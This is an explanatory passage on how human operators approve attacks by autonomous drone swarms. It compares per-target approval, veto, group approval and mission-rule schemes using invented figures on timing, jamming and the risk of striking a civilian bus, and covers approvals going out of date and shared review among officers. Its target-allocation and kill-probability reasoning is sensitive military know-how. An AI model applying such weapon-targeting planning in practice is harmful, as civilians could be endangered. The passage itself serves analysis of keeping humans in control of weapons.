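Suppose eight identical drones are circling an area and their software reports five targets, worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 4. If each drone has the kill probability of 0.56 used earlier, the best plan is to send two drones to each of the first three targets and one to each of the others. One operator must approve the attack and needs 8 seconds per decision, as in the missile defense example.

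At eight seconds per approval, approving every pairing of drone and target takes 64 seconds in total, while approving only the five targets takes 40. The ship's operator facing missiles flying at 300 meters a second had 39 seconds, so the fifth approval would have come one second too late. If the drones can circle for another ten minutes, their operator can spend two minutes on each target. If the targets are trucks that will reach a tunnel in 25 seconds, the operator has time for only three approvals.

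It is better to approve targets than pairings because the pairings keep changing. If the operator rejects the target worth 8, the software would send one of its two drones to the most valuable target and the other to a target that has only one drone. If the operator had to approve each pairing, these two new ones would add 16 seconds. Once the operator has decided whether a target is hostile and whether to attack it now, the software can usually choose the drone. The exception is when the choice affects the danger to bystanders, for instance because one drone carries a larger warhead.

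Suppose one of the five targets is a civilian bus. The operator has a 50 percent chance of noticing it in an 8-second look at that target alone, but only a 10 percent chance when one 8-second look has to cover all five. These numbers are also invented. The last column shows what happens if the link fails before the operator can answer.

| Scheme | Operator's time during the attack | Chance that the drones attack the bus | If the link fails |
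|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | 40 s | 50% | No attack |
| Veto over each target | 40 s | 50% | Attack on all five |
| One approval for the group | 8 s | 90% | No attack |
| Mission rules only | None | 100% | Attack on all five |

Approval and veto look the same as long as the link works, but if jamming cuts it, the operator can no longer veto targets and only the approval of the mission remains. Approving the whole group at once saves 32 seconds but gives up most of the protection, and there is little reason to do that with ten minutes available. If spending a full minute on each target raised the chance of noticing the bus to 80 percent, the operator would need five minutes, and the risk to the bus would fall to 20 percent.

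The approval can also go out of date. If a drone is 1.5 kilometers away and flies at 25 meters a second, it arrives a minute after the order to attack. When all the drones wait for the fifth approval, the first approval is about a minute and a half old at impact. In that time a truck moving at 10 meters a second travels more than 900 meters, and people may gather around a parked one. Sari argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it when activating a weapon that will pick its own targets. The Red Cross, by his account, suggests that the operator must complete the check before launch. On either view, an approval for one truck should not let the drone switch to another, and it should expire unless someone renews it.

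With 80 drones and 50 targets, a single operator would need almost seven minutes to look once at all 50 targets. Lowrance and colleagues propose dividing the final decisions among several officers and sending targets from busy teams to others. Five officers could review the 50 targets in 80 seconds. The researchers would also let targets skip some earlier human checks when the software is confident and the commander accepts the risk. A person would still give final authorization for every target but, much like a Patriot operator, would be looking at a finished recommendation.
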